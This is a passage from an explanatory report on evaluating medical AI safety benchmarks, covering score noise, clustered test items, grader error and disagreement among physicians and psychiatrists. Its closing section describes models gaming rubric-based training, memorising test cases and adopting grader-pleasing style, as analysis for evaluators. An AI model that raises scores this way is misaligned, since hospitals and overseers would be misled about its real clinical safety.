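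| Ceiling | Clinical tools tied, room left for general models | Reached on K-Bench; leaders tied well below it on HealthBench-Psych | Not reached | Unclear; experts score 21.1% |
| Agreed guidelines | For many conditions | Still changing for chatbots | Laws define the banned activities | Experts agree on answers, not on acceptable risk |
| Recognised harm scale | Yes | Each test has its own | No | No |
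| Real cases | Yes, lightly altered | Forum questions in CounselBench, mostly simulations elsewhere | No | No |

Medicine's three advantages don't guarantee that a test can separate the best systems. NOHARM has all of them, but its four clinical tools are tied. FORTRESS separates its top entries without a harm scale or real cases. The advantages mainly help people interpret a difference once a test has found one. For example, a doctor can check a severe error in NOHARM against a guideline and say what might have happened to the patient.

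Mental health is the closest of these fields to medicine, but its experts are still working out what a chatbot should do. Belli and colleagues expect their rubric to change, perhaps dramatically, as evidence and regulation develop. Guidelines for therapists don't transfer directly, because a therapist can call someone the next day or arrange emergency care and most chatbots can't. In security, the law defines which activities are criminal but provides no measure of how much a partial answer adds to what a criminal could find elsewhere.

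Real cases are hard to get in every field except medicine, where hospitals already have records of what doctors asked. Vowels and colleagues found that their simulated patients used language similar to that of real people who had talked to a mental-health chatbot. But the studies those people came from had excluded anyone who showed signs of risk, so the comparison covers only calm conversations. Transluce got closer to real crises. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. This protects users' privacy, but it means the companies being tested supply part of the evidence about what a realistic test should contain.

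## How large a score difference must be before it means anything

A test's noise floor is the smallest score difference that exceeds what sampling and grading error would produce. If one medical AI tool makes severe errors in 3% of cases and another in 6%, whether the gap is real depends on this threshold. Much of the current practice for calculating the noise floor goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats a benchmark as an experiment whose questions are a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Each model would have scored differently on a different sample.

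### Sampling error

Suppose model A would make a severe error in 3% of all possible test cases and model B in 6%, and each answers its own random set of 100. A would average three severe errors and B six, but luck can easily change either count by two.

The standard error of the gap is √(0.03 × 0.97/100 + 0.06 × 0.94/100), or 2.9 percentage points, so the true gap of 3 points is about one standard error. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.7 points here. Two equally safe models would produce a gap that large only 5% of the time. A test of this size would detect the difference between A and B about 18% of the time.

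For a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two models, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors. If the models fail 3% and 6% of the time, that requires 2.8² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.06 × 0.94)/0.03², or about 745 cases per model. With only 100 cases each, the test would have the same chance of telling model A from a rival only if the rival failed about 14% of the time. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does this calculation, so a hospital can check whether a test is large enough before paying for it.

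These formulas become unreliable when errors are rare and tests are small. A model with no severe errors in 100 cases would have a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that another hundred cases could not reveal one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend other methods, such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to 3.7% in this example and from 1.0% to 8.5% for a model with three errors in 100 cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from repeatedly resampling the data, the general approach behind NOHARM's margins, were also too narrow on small samples.

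Sampling error matters only when generalizing beyond the cases in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to *New Report*, a summary of that work by the US standards agency NIST, two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population.

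A hospital cares about the wider population, since its own patients aren't in the test. But the margin of error accounts only for chance in which cases were drawn from one population, not for differences between the Stanford patients in NOHARM and those at a rural clinic.

### Giving both models the same cases

The figure of 745 assumes that each model answers different cases. If both answer the same cases, a hard case tends to lower both scores, so much of the effect of luck on the difference between them cancels out.

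In 1,000 shared cases, model A fails about 30 and model B about 60. If their failures were unrelated, they would both fail only about two of the same cases and would get different results on about 86. If they instead fail 20 of the same cases, A alone fails 10 and B alone fails 40, so their results differ on only 50. The gap is still 30 cases, but fewer cases add random variation to it, so the number of shared cases needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap falls from 745 to about 430.

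Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that pairing their results case by case typically halves the variance of the gap between their scores. That would reduce the number of cases needed to about 370. Wang's benchmarks include coding and mathematics tests, and the reduction for medical harm could be larger or smaller. The calculation also requires each model's result on every case, so nobody can do it from a leaderboard that publishes only averages.

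Scores are also noisy because a model may answer the same case differently each time. Wang found that in paired comparisons this usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does. Testers can reduce it by averaging several answers to each question, though averaging can't remove the noise that comes from having too few questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap between two typical models is about 11 points if the tester ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing reduces it to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

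### Eleven versions of the same case

NOHARM's 1,100 items are 100 cases in 11 versions each, and a model that misses the critical action in one version will often miss it in the others, so the items are not independent. If they were, the 3-point gap between A and B would be 3.4 standard errors, which is highly significant.

Wu and colleagues report an intraclass correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, meaning that 50% to 85% of the total variation comes from differences between cases. This is also the correlation between two versions of the same case, so we can use it to work out how much information the extra versions add.

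1. Call the number of versions m, the variance of each version's score V, and the correlation between any two versions r.
2. If the versions were independent, the variance of their total would be mV.
3. Because they are correlated, each version also shares variation with the m − 1 others. This adds m(m − 1)rV.
4. The variance of the total is therefore mV × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The term in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)r, is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance. With m = 11, it is 6 at a correlation of 0.5 and 9.5 at 0.85. NOHARM's 1,100 items are therefore equivalent to roughly 116 to 183 independent ones, and the gap between A and B falls from 3.4 standard errors to between 1.1 and 1.4.

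Writing more versions of each case would hardly help. Even with infinitely many versions, 100 cases would be equivalent to at most 118 to 200 independent cases. A test with 11 versions of each case would need about 410 to 640 cases to match 745 independent ones, before any reduction from pairing.

By the same calculation, NOHARM's published severe-error rates for LiSA (2.9%) and GPT-5.5 (8.9%) are about 2.0 to 2.5 standard errors apart, which is close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pairing the two models' results case by case would probably strengthen the evidence. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick are 3.3 to 4.1 standard errors apart, so that difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

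Miller found inflation of similar size in real results. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for clustering made the standard error three times as large. On another reading test, RACE-H, it changed the standard error by only 10%. Testers therefore have to measure the correlation instead of guessing it.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested the design effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. When a small model answered 100 problems from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points. Intervals calculated without accounting for the clustering should have contained the true score 95% of the time but did so only 51% of the time.

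The measured correlation was about 0.74. For that correlation, the simple formula predicts 2.8 times as much variation, but the actual ratio was about 3.5. Qiu traced the difference to the limited supply of templates. Drawing 100 of them used up so much of the pool that the scores varied unusually little. Once Qiu allowed for this, the prediction was almost exact.

Clustering can also affect rubric tests. HealthBench grades each reply on about ten criteria, which are unlikely to be independent. The problem is worse in Ismail and colleagues' comparison, which has 184 criteria from five cases. If criteria from the same case had a correlation of even 0.1, all 184 would provide only about as much information as 40 independent ones.

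### Errors made by the grader

So far, the calculations have assumed that the grader recognises every severe error. Two numbers describe how well it does. Sensitivity is the share of real severe errors that it flags, and specificity is the share of answers without a severe error that it correctly clears. If the true severe-error rate is p, the test will on average report:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

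The first part of the sum is the real errors that the grader catches, and the second is false alarms. Suppose sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.98, and that in 1,000 answers each, model A makes 30 severe errors and model B makes 60. For model A, the grader catches 27 of the 30 errors and wrongly flags 2% of the other 970 answers, or about 19. The total is 46, an observed rate of 4.6%. For model B, the grader catches 54 of the 60 errors and adds about 19 false alarms, which gives 7.3%.

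A's recorded rate rises by half even though the grader is right about 98% of the time, because harmless answers greatly outnumber harmful ones. More than 40% of A's recorded errors are false alarms. B now looks 1.6 times as dangerous as A instead of twice as dangerous, and the gap between their rates shrinks from 3 points to 2.6. Detecting that gap now takes about 1,260 separate cases, up from 745.

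The table combines these sources of error for A and B on a test structured like NOHARM. It assumes that pairing halves the variance, as in Wang's results, and that grading errors don't change the correlation between versions.

| Test design | Standard error of the gap (points) | Noise floor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 separate cases per model, perfect grader | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| 11 versions of each case | 2.2 to 2.7 | 4.2 to 5.3 |
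| Imperfect grader as well | 2.5 to 3.1 | 4.8 to 6.1 |
| Both models answer the same cases | 1.7 to 2.2 | 3.4 to 4.3 |

The expected gap of 2.6 points is below the noise floor in every row. A hospital could easily see no significant difference between A and B, although one makes twice as many severe errors as the other.

Random grading errors shift both models' rates in the same predictable way, so with enough cases A will still come out ahead. A bias towards one model's style can reverse that order. NOHARM's strict treatment of implied advice, for example, could give a terse model more false alarms. If the grader's specificity were 0.95 for A and 0.98 for B, A's observed rate would be 7.6% and B's would stay at 7.3%. The safer model would look slightly worse, and adding cases would narrow the margin of error without correcting the order.

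Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal on real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but an automated grader scored it 12.7 points lower (95% interval: 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. This is an extreme case, since the grader in the worked example scores 0.88, but it shows that a result can have a narrow margin of error and still be badly biased.

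If testers know how often the grader is wrong, they can correct for it. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For model A, this gives (0.0464 − 0.02)/0.88, or 3%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the method as a classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

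Testers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people check some of the grader's decisions. If physicians check 200 harmless answers, the uncertainty about specificity alone leaves a margin of about 2 points either side of A's 3%. This uncertainty mostly cancels out when comparing two models, but only if the grader is equally accurate on both. In Fiedler's biology example, the grader was not equally accurate, and a correction that assumed equal accuracy put Gemma 33 points behind, even further from the truth. A correction based on separate checks of each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead. Hospitals should therefore ask for the grader's error rates on each model, which a single figure for its agreement with physicians doesn't provide.

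### Comparing many models at once

The usual significance threshold allows a 5% risk of finding a false difference between two models, and a leaderboard contains many pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of runs. Mandujano Reyes then compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ, but only three still did after correcting for the number of comparisons.

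The simplest correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. For the six pairs among NOHARM's four clinical tools, this raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.64. In the example above, the noise floor for models tested on the same cases would rise to between 4.6 and 5.8 points. Wu and colleagues used a somewhat less strict correction, but their finding of no significant differences among the tools is still only weak evidence that the tools are equally safe.

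Picking the best and worst models after seeing the scores also exaggerates the gap between them. If five models all have a true severe-error rate of 5% and each answers 100 separate cases, the highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 5 points on average, by chance alone.

### Ceilings and rare errors

Mistakes in the rubric can keep even a perfect model from getting a perfect score. Suppose 5% of a test's equally weighted criteria are faulty, so that a correct answer fails them. A perfect model then meets 95% of the criteria. If the grader also misjudges 5% of the criteria, the model's expected score is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90.5%. Two models that score 88% and 90% may seem to have about ten points left to gain, when they have almost none. Akhtar and colleagues also warn that top models may score alike because of flaws in the benchmark or noise in the evaluation.

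Raters' mistakes can give even a perfect model a severe-error rate above zero. If NOHARM's raters had wrongly marked an action as critical in two of the 100 cases, a perfect model would leave out both actions and have a severe-error rate of 2%. LiSA's 2.9% would then be very close to the best possible result. Requiring all three raters to agree makes such mistakes less likely but can't rule them out.

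Rare errors are also harder to compare. In each row of the table below, one model makes twice as many severe errors as the other. The other columns show how many separate cases each model would need for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The last column assumes the same grader as before.

| True severe-error rates | Cases per model, perfect grader | Cases per model, imperfect grader |
|---|---|---|
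| 12% and 24% | 160 | 200 |
| 6% and 12% | 350 | 500 |
| 3% and 6% | 745 | 1,260 |
| 1.5% and 3% | 1,530 | 3,440 |
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,670 | 21,000 |

As true error rates fall, false alarms make up a larger share of the errors recorded. At true rates of 0.5% and 1%, most recorded errors are false alarms, so improving the grader would help more than adding a few hundred cases.

Testers could instead add cases that models still get wrong, but the error rate would then describe ordinary practice less well. They could also use a score that counts milder errors, as NOHARM's main score does. This makes better use of a small test, but it measures severe errors less directly, which is a drawback for a hospital that mainly fears those errors.

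### Why noisy scores weaken correlations

Noise also makes it harder to tell whether medical safety is a separate ability from general intelligence. In December 2025, NOHARM scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the Arena leaderboard. Two noisy tests will correlate imperfectly even if they measure the same thing, so this correlation alone doesn't show that safety is a separate ability.

A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. Noise that is independent between two tests adds to the variation in each test's scores but not to how much the scores vary together, so it weakens the correlation between them. The observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If both reliabilities are 0.8, the multiplier is √(0.8 × 0.8), or 0.8, and an observed correlation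 of 0.64 implies a true one of about 0.80.

A moderate correlation therefore doesn't prove that safety is a separate ability. A correlation of 0.80 wouldn't prove that it is the same ability either, because more than a third of the variation in safety would still be unrelated to the Arena score. The estimate is also imprecise. If the correlation covered all 31 models in the December study, its 95% interval would run from about 0.37 to 0.81, and the corrected value could be anywhere from 0.46 to 1.

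NOHARM's reliability may be higher than 0.8. In July, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between models' scores on the public and private cases, which suggests a reliability of about 0.95 across the models tested. If the December version was equally reliable and Arena's reliability was 0.8, the corrected correlation would be about 0.73.

Reliability depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 9 points, the reliability is 81/(81 + 4), or 0.95. Among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 4/(4 + 4), or 0.5. Two tests with that reliability would have an expected correlation of only 0.5 even if they measured the same thing. Some of the conflicting rankings of leading models may therefore be noise, so they don't prove that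 the tests measure different kinds of safety.

High reliability doesn't rule out grader bias. If a grader marks one model down for its terse style on every case, that model's public and private scores will agree closely, but both will be too low.

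## How often experts and automated graders disagree

Testers can correct a score for grading errors if they know how often the grader is wrong, but medical advice rarely has an answer key, so they usually measure how often graders agree with each other. Published figures range from 95.5% agreement among NOHARM's physicians to worse-than-chance agreement among psychiatrists rating chatbots. The range is wide partly because experts disagree more on some questions than others, and partly because the figures measure different things.

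### Three measures of agreement

Suppose two physicians each decide whether 400 answers meet a criterion.

| | B: met | B: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: met** | 263 | 45 | 308 |
| **A: not met** | 45 | 47 | 92 |
| **Total** | 308 | 92 | 400 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which they give the same mark, (263 + 47)/400, or 77.5%.

Much of that 77.5% agreement could be chance, because each physician marks 77% of answers as met. Two people who did so at random would both choose "met" on 59.3% of answers and "not met" on 5.3%, and so agree on 64.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (77.5 − 64.6)/(100 − 64.6), or 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

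Intraclass correlation can also measure agreement, as the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers. If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, the variance of all the marks is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Two marks on the same answer have a variance of 0 if the physicians agree and 0.5 if they don't. They disagree 22.5% of the time, so the average is 0.225 × 0.5, or 0.113. The other 0.064 comes from differences between answers, so the intraclass correlation is 0.064/0.177, or 0.36 again.

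Unweighted kappa and intraclass correlation give different results on longer scales, such as 1 to 5, because intraclass correlation gives credit for near misses, as does weighted kappa. Intraclass correlation is usually higher in versions that ignore differences in how strict raters are, or that measure the reliability of several raters' average score instead of a single rater's.

Kappa also depends on the share of answers that pass. If the physicians had passed only half of them, the same 77.5% agreement would give a kappa of 0.55.

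### Disagreement on HealthBench

The rates in that table match HealthBench's. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case paired one answer with one criterion. The physicians marked 77.0% of the criteria as met and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, so their chance-corrected agreement is roughly 0.36.

That level of agreement is low, considering that the judgments cover only HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria, which other physicians had endorsed. The graders disagreed about whether answers met those criteria. These data don't show how well physicians agree on the far more numerous criteria written for individual conversations.

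Borgohain and Mariathas then divided up the variation in the marks. Differences in physicians' strictness explained 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%, since some are harder to meet than others. They attribute the remaining 81.8% mainly to physicians reacting differently to particular cases.

But their statistical model has no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers. The remainder would have been large even if the physicians had agreed on every case, because some answers meet a given criterion and others don't.

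The disagreement rate can be used to estimate how much of the 81.8% is disagreement and how much is real differences between answers. Variation between marks on the same answer is 0.113, or about 62% of the study's total of 0.181. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 60 percentage points of disagreement and about 22 points of real differences between answers. In another version of the model, physicians could be stricter on some criteria than on others, and these differences accounted for about half of the 15.8% first attributed to the criteria. Allowing for that lowers the disagreement to about 52 points.

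Little of this disagreement has a known cause. Removing the seven physicians whose marks were most unusual lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points. No two specialties differed significantly in how often they disagreed. A statistical model that used the full text of the conversation, answer and criterion predicted disagreement no better than chance.

Physicians disagreed most on borderline answers. They disagreed on 38.5% of cases in the group with the lowest pass rates, where fewer than half the marks were "met", and on 1.9% in the group where nearly all were. Part of this gap is arithmetic, because physicians can't disagree often in a group where nearly all the marks are "met". After Borgohain and Mariathas adjusted for this, answer quality explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

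Physicians also disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous. They disagreed on 28.0% of these cases, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the rate was only 13.4%. Physicians can apparently agree on how to discuss an open medical question, but they may make different assumptions when the patient's age or dose is missing.

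Adding the missing facts to test cases would reduce disagreement only modestly, because this kind of uncertainty explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real patients also leave things out, and a good model should notice when they do. HealthBench has a theme for this skill, and physicians disagreed more on it (30.0%) than on any other.

### What NOHARM's 95.5% covers

Wu and colleagues report that the physicians who rated NOHARM's actions reached 95.5% concordance. Three ratings are concordant if they fall within a three-point range on the nine-point scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 therefore count as agreement, although they mean that omitting the action would cause mild, moderate and severe harm, respectively.

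If three physicians agreed that an action was appropriate but chose between 7, 8 and 9 at random, they would always be concordant, but all three would choose 9 only once in 27 times. The 95.5% figure is good evidence that physicians agree on whether to do something, but it is little evidence that they agree on how harmful a mistake would be. It also excludes uncertain actions, which fall between appropriate and inappropriate.

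Wu and colleagues also report that, by a stricter measure, the physicians agreed on 84% of actions, meaning that the three ratings were identical or only one differed, by a single point. Random ratings, with each number equally likely, would agree this closely 56% of the time, so the physicians probably agreed on severity more than chance would explain. The comparison is rough, because physicians who favoured one number would agree more often by chance.

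The severe-error rate uses only unanimous ratings. The table shows how this compares with a majority rule if the physicians judge independently.

| Chance that each physician rates an action severe | Counts as severe if two of three agree | Counts as severe only if all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 51% |
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 20% | 10% | 1% |

Requiring unanimity excludes almost every action that few physicians consider severe, but it also downgrades many that most consider severe. A model can omit a downgraded action without automatically scoring zero for the case.

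LiSA's severe-error rate of 2.9% is the share of cases with an error that three physicians all considered severe. Under a majority rule, no system's rate could fall and most would probably rise, as would the 37% rate for doing nothing. If a hospital asked one of its own doctors to review the same answers, that doctor would probably report more severe errors.

Wu and colleagues defend the severe ratings by citing the unanimity rule and a kappa above 0.8 between the automated grader and physicians. But that kappa measures agreement on whether an answer contains a listed action, not whether physicians agree on how harmful leaving the action out would be.

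### Automated graders compared with physicians

Wu and colleagues tested NOHARM's grader against 1,410 labels from three physicians, who marked whether answers addressed an action fully, partly or not at all. The weighted kappa averaged 0.784 between physicians and 0.804 between the grader and the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar result for HealthBench, where agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between physicians and between physicians and the grader.

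A grader can agree with physicians as often as they agree with each other and still make many mistakes. Suppose each physician marks 90% of answers correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. Two physicians will agree 82% of the time, because they are both right on 81% of answers and both wrong on 1%. A grader that is also right 90% of the time will agree with each physician 82% of the time, while a perfect grader would agree 90% of the time. Matching the physicians' rate therefore suggests that a grader is about as accurate as one physician.

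Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from a panel of three language models with clinicians' ratings in *MedHELM*, a set of tests covering many medical tasks. The panel agreed with the clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.47 and 0.43. According to the published version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), 20 clinicians rated accuracy, completeness and clarity on only 56 answers from two of the tests.

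The panel's apparent lead over the clinicians is well within the margin of error, since the 95% interval for its score of 0.47 runs from 0.10 to 0.69. A simple measure of how closely an answer's wording resembles a reference text also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, although it involves no medical judgment. The panel did worse than the clinicians on clinical notes and better on patients' questions.

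*Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* found a similar split when a language model, a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee graded answers to questions about eyes.

| What the raters judged | Measure | Between people | Between grader and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOHARM: whether an answer includes an action | Weighted kappa | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| MedHELM: clinical notes | Intraclass correlation | 0.46 | 0.31 |
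| MedHELM: answers to patients' questions | Intraclass correlation | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Eye questions: accuracy | Kappa | 0.66 | 0.75 to 0.79 |
| Eye questions: completeness | Kappa | 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.47 |

On the eye questions, the grader was weaker at judging completeness than accuracy. This matters for harm tests because most of the severe errors in NOHARM are omissions. NOHARM reduces the problem by giving its grader a list of actions to look for, so the grader doesn't have to work out what is missing.

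The most critical study of medical graders appeared in November. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital documents. If a well-performing model had replaced the experts on each rating task, 57.2% of the ratings would have been different. The grader tended to overrate accuracy and underrate thoroughness.

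The best grader missed 10% of the serious errors in letters to cancer patients (95% interval: 5% to 18%) and raised many false alarms. MedGemma, a model built for medicine, missed 87% under one set of instructions.

Pakull and colleagues also report that graders diverged most from the experts on rated items where the experts were unanimous, but their measure penalises a wrong rating more heavily on those items, and the graders' average error there was slightly smaller. The study covers one hospital and no closed models, so the results may not apply to NOHARM's grader, but they show why a hospital should check a grader on the kind of judgment the grader will make.

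### Mental health

Experts may disagree most about how a chatbot should respond to someone in distress. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists trained for 90 minutes and then scored 360 replies from four models on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The replies answered invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and ADHD. The intraclass correlation for a single rater ranged from 0.09 to 0.30.

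Agreement among the psychiatrists was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply states the limits of what an AI can do. Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but works for any number of raters, was −0.20, worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, and later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another, more lenient psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The lenient psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the strict one gave 163 of those a 2.

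Ratings varied slightly more on replies about hallucinations and suicide than on replies about ADHD. On a five-point scale, the typical distance from the average rating was 0.60 points for the first two topics and 0.46 for ADHD.

The low agreement on potential harm is harder to interpret. The strict psychiatrist's average was above 4.7 on both harm scales, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that the replies seemed very dangerous. But they also describe 5 as the best score on every scale, which would mean the psychiatrist thought nearly all the replies were safe. If most replies did score near 5, the intraclass correlation would be low even if the psychiatrists largely agreed, because their scores would hardly differ from one reply to the next.

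Psychiatrists may not be much less consistent than other clinicians. MedHELM's figures are for the average of several raters' scores. The psychiatrists' results rise to between 0.22 and 0.56 when calculated the same way, and five of the eight exceed the 0.43 agreement between MedHELM's clinicians. Bedi and colleagues describe their panel's 0.47 as good agreement, but it would be only fair on the scale that Jafari and colleagues use.

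Automated graders also disagree about mental health. In August, Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages from 20 scenarios. Agreement (alpha) was 0.80 on whether there was a crisis, but 0.40 on the overall safety score and 0.24 on empathy. Claude judged that 30.8% of the relevant replies handled a crisis badly, compared with 9.7% for Gemini. Gemini gave full marks to one reply in which the chatbot neither offered resources to a user holding blades nor involved the parent who was present.

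Keeman and Keeman conclude that no single frontier model can reliably grade psychological safety, and that averaging the three models' grades would make the score too lenient because of Gemini. The disagreement between the models is well documented across all 3,000 messages. The evidence on which model is right is much weaker, because it comes from one psychologist who helped design the test and rated 173 messages, only about 11 of which involved handling a crisis. Two of the three models were also small and cheap. The researchers' company has released a competing grader.

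Other studies are more encouraging. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of VERA-MH, found a reliability of 0.81 between GPT-4o's ratings and the clinicians' consensus. When the researchers treated GPT-4o as one more rater, overall reliability was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), people who graded replies to users with psychosis also agreed substantially with one another, and a single model matched their grades slightly better than a panel of models did. Keeman and Keeman point out that the single model's kappa of 0.75 fell to 0.34 on one of the more abstract criteria. The human raters in that study were not specialists, so their agreement doesn't show that psychiatrists would agree.

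Agreement seems to depend heavily on what graders are asked. VERA-MH's grader answers specific questions, and Keeman and Keeman's graders agreed on whether there was a crisis. Raters agree much less on how empathetic a reply was or how clearly it should state an AI's limits.

### Disagreement in ordinary medicine

Doctors also disagree when no AI is involved. In a 2015 study of breast biopsies by Joann Elmore and colleagues, agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for benign tissue with abnormal-looking cells, known as atypia (highlighted by the pathologist Andrew Beck in *Progress in Medicine*, 2015). As on HealthBench, the experts disagreed more on borderline cases than on clear ones.

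Pathologists also disagree with their own earlier diagnoses. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists reread the same biopsies about six months later. They repeated their diagnosis in 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of cases with atypia. Much of the disagreement about atypia may therefore come from individual pathologists reading the same biopsy inconsistently.

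Clinicians disagree even when they use formal guidelines. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians used a European guideline to sort 30 invented patients into three levels of heart risk. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.44. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a kappa of 0.28 for diagnosing major depression in trials of the standard American psychiatric manual. HealthBench's 0.36 is therefore not unusual for medicine, although kappas are only roughly comparable between tasks with different mixes of cases.

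### Error to reduce or information to keep

Borgohain and Mariathas draw on *Noise*, a book by psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues about unwanted variation in professional judgment. In this view, a model's score shouldn't depend on which physician grades it, and testers should reduce disagreement with clearer criteria, more detailed cases and more graders.

More graders help if the disagreement is random. If the agreement between single raters is r, the reliability of an average over k raters is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). At HealthBench's agreement of 0.36, the average grade from two physicians has a reliability of 0.53, rising to 0.63 with three and 0.80 with seven. In HealthBench's data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two physicians.

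Jafari and colleagues argue that some disagreement is information worth keeping. Averaging a 4 and a 2 for boundaries gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's standard. More psychiatrists would make the average more stable but wouldn't settle whether a chatbot should keep reminding people that it is an AI. They suggest that experts state their approach before they start rating, testers report ratings separately for each approach, and chatbots act more cautiously or involve a person where experts disagree most.

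Separate ratings would make it harder to produce a single ranking, and three psychiatrists are too few to tell whether a disagreement reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. But separate ratings are practical for a question like boundaries. A test could report how many replies meet the strict standard and how many meet the lenient one, and a hospital could use whichever figure matches its policy.

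To measure how much disagreement is error, testers could ask physicians to grade the same answers twice. A physician who changes a mark without new information was wrong at least once, while two physicians who repeat their marks and still differ probably have different standards. Neither HealthBench nor Jafari and colleagues collected repeat ratings. In HealthBench, consistent differences between physicians, both in general and on particular criteria, explain about 10% of the variation in marks. Most of the remaining disagreement could be inconsistency or different views of particular cases, and only repeat ratings could show which.

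## Whether developers train their models to the new tests

Some developers of medical AI use rubrics to train their models as well as to test them. Grading mistakes then do more harm, because training can teach a model to repeat whatever earned it undeserved points. Higher scores also become harder to interpret.

### Four ways to raise a score

| What the model learns | Example | Evidence that would reveal it |
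|---|---|---|
| The medical skill | It knows which heart tablets are dangerous to a toddler | Scores also rise on tests with other formats and graders, and physicians find fewer errors |
| The style that graders reward | It adds more warnings and follow-up advice to every answer | The gain shrinks after an adjustment for length, or vanishes when graders work without the rubric |
| Criteria similar to the test's | It always asks for a tablet's name and strength, because similar rubrics give points for that | The gain is much larger on this test than on other tests of the same skill |
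| The test cases themselves | It reproduces the expected answer to a case it has seen | Scores are much higher on public cases than on private ones |

Memorising test cases doesn't help a model advise a hospital's patients, who aren't in the test. The value of learning a test's preferred style is less clear, since extra advice might prevent an omission or bury the most important instruction. Training on similar criteria can also teach a model real medicine, just as past exam papers teach students some of the subject.

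### Rubrics as a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. With a rubric as the reward, each round has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. An automated grader scores each answer against the rubric.
3. Training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

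In the earlier example of the child who swallowed a heart tablet, the three answers scored 1.0, 0.2 and 0.3, an average of 0.5. Training would push the model towards the first answer and away from the other two.

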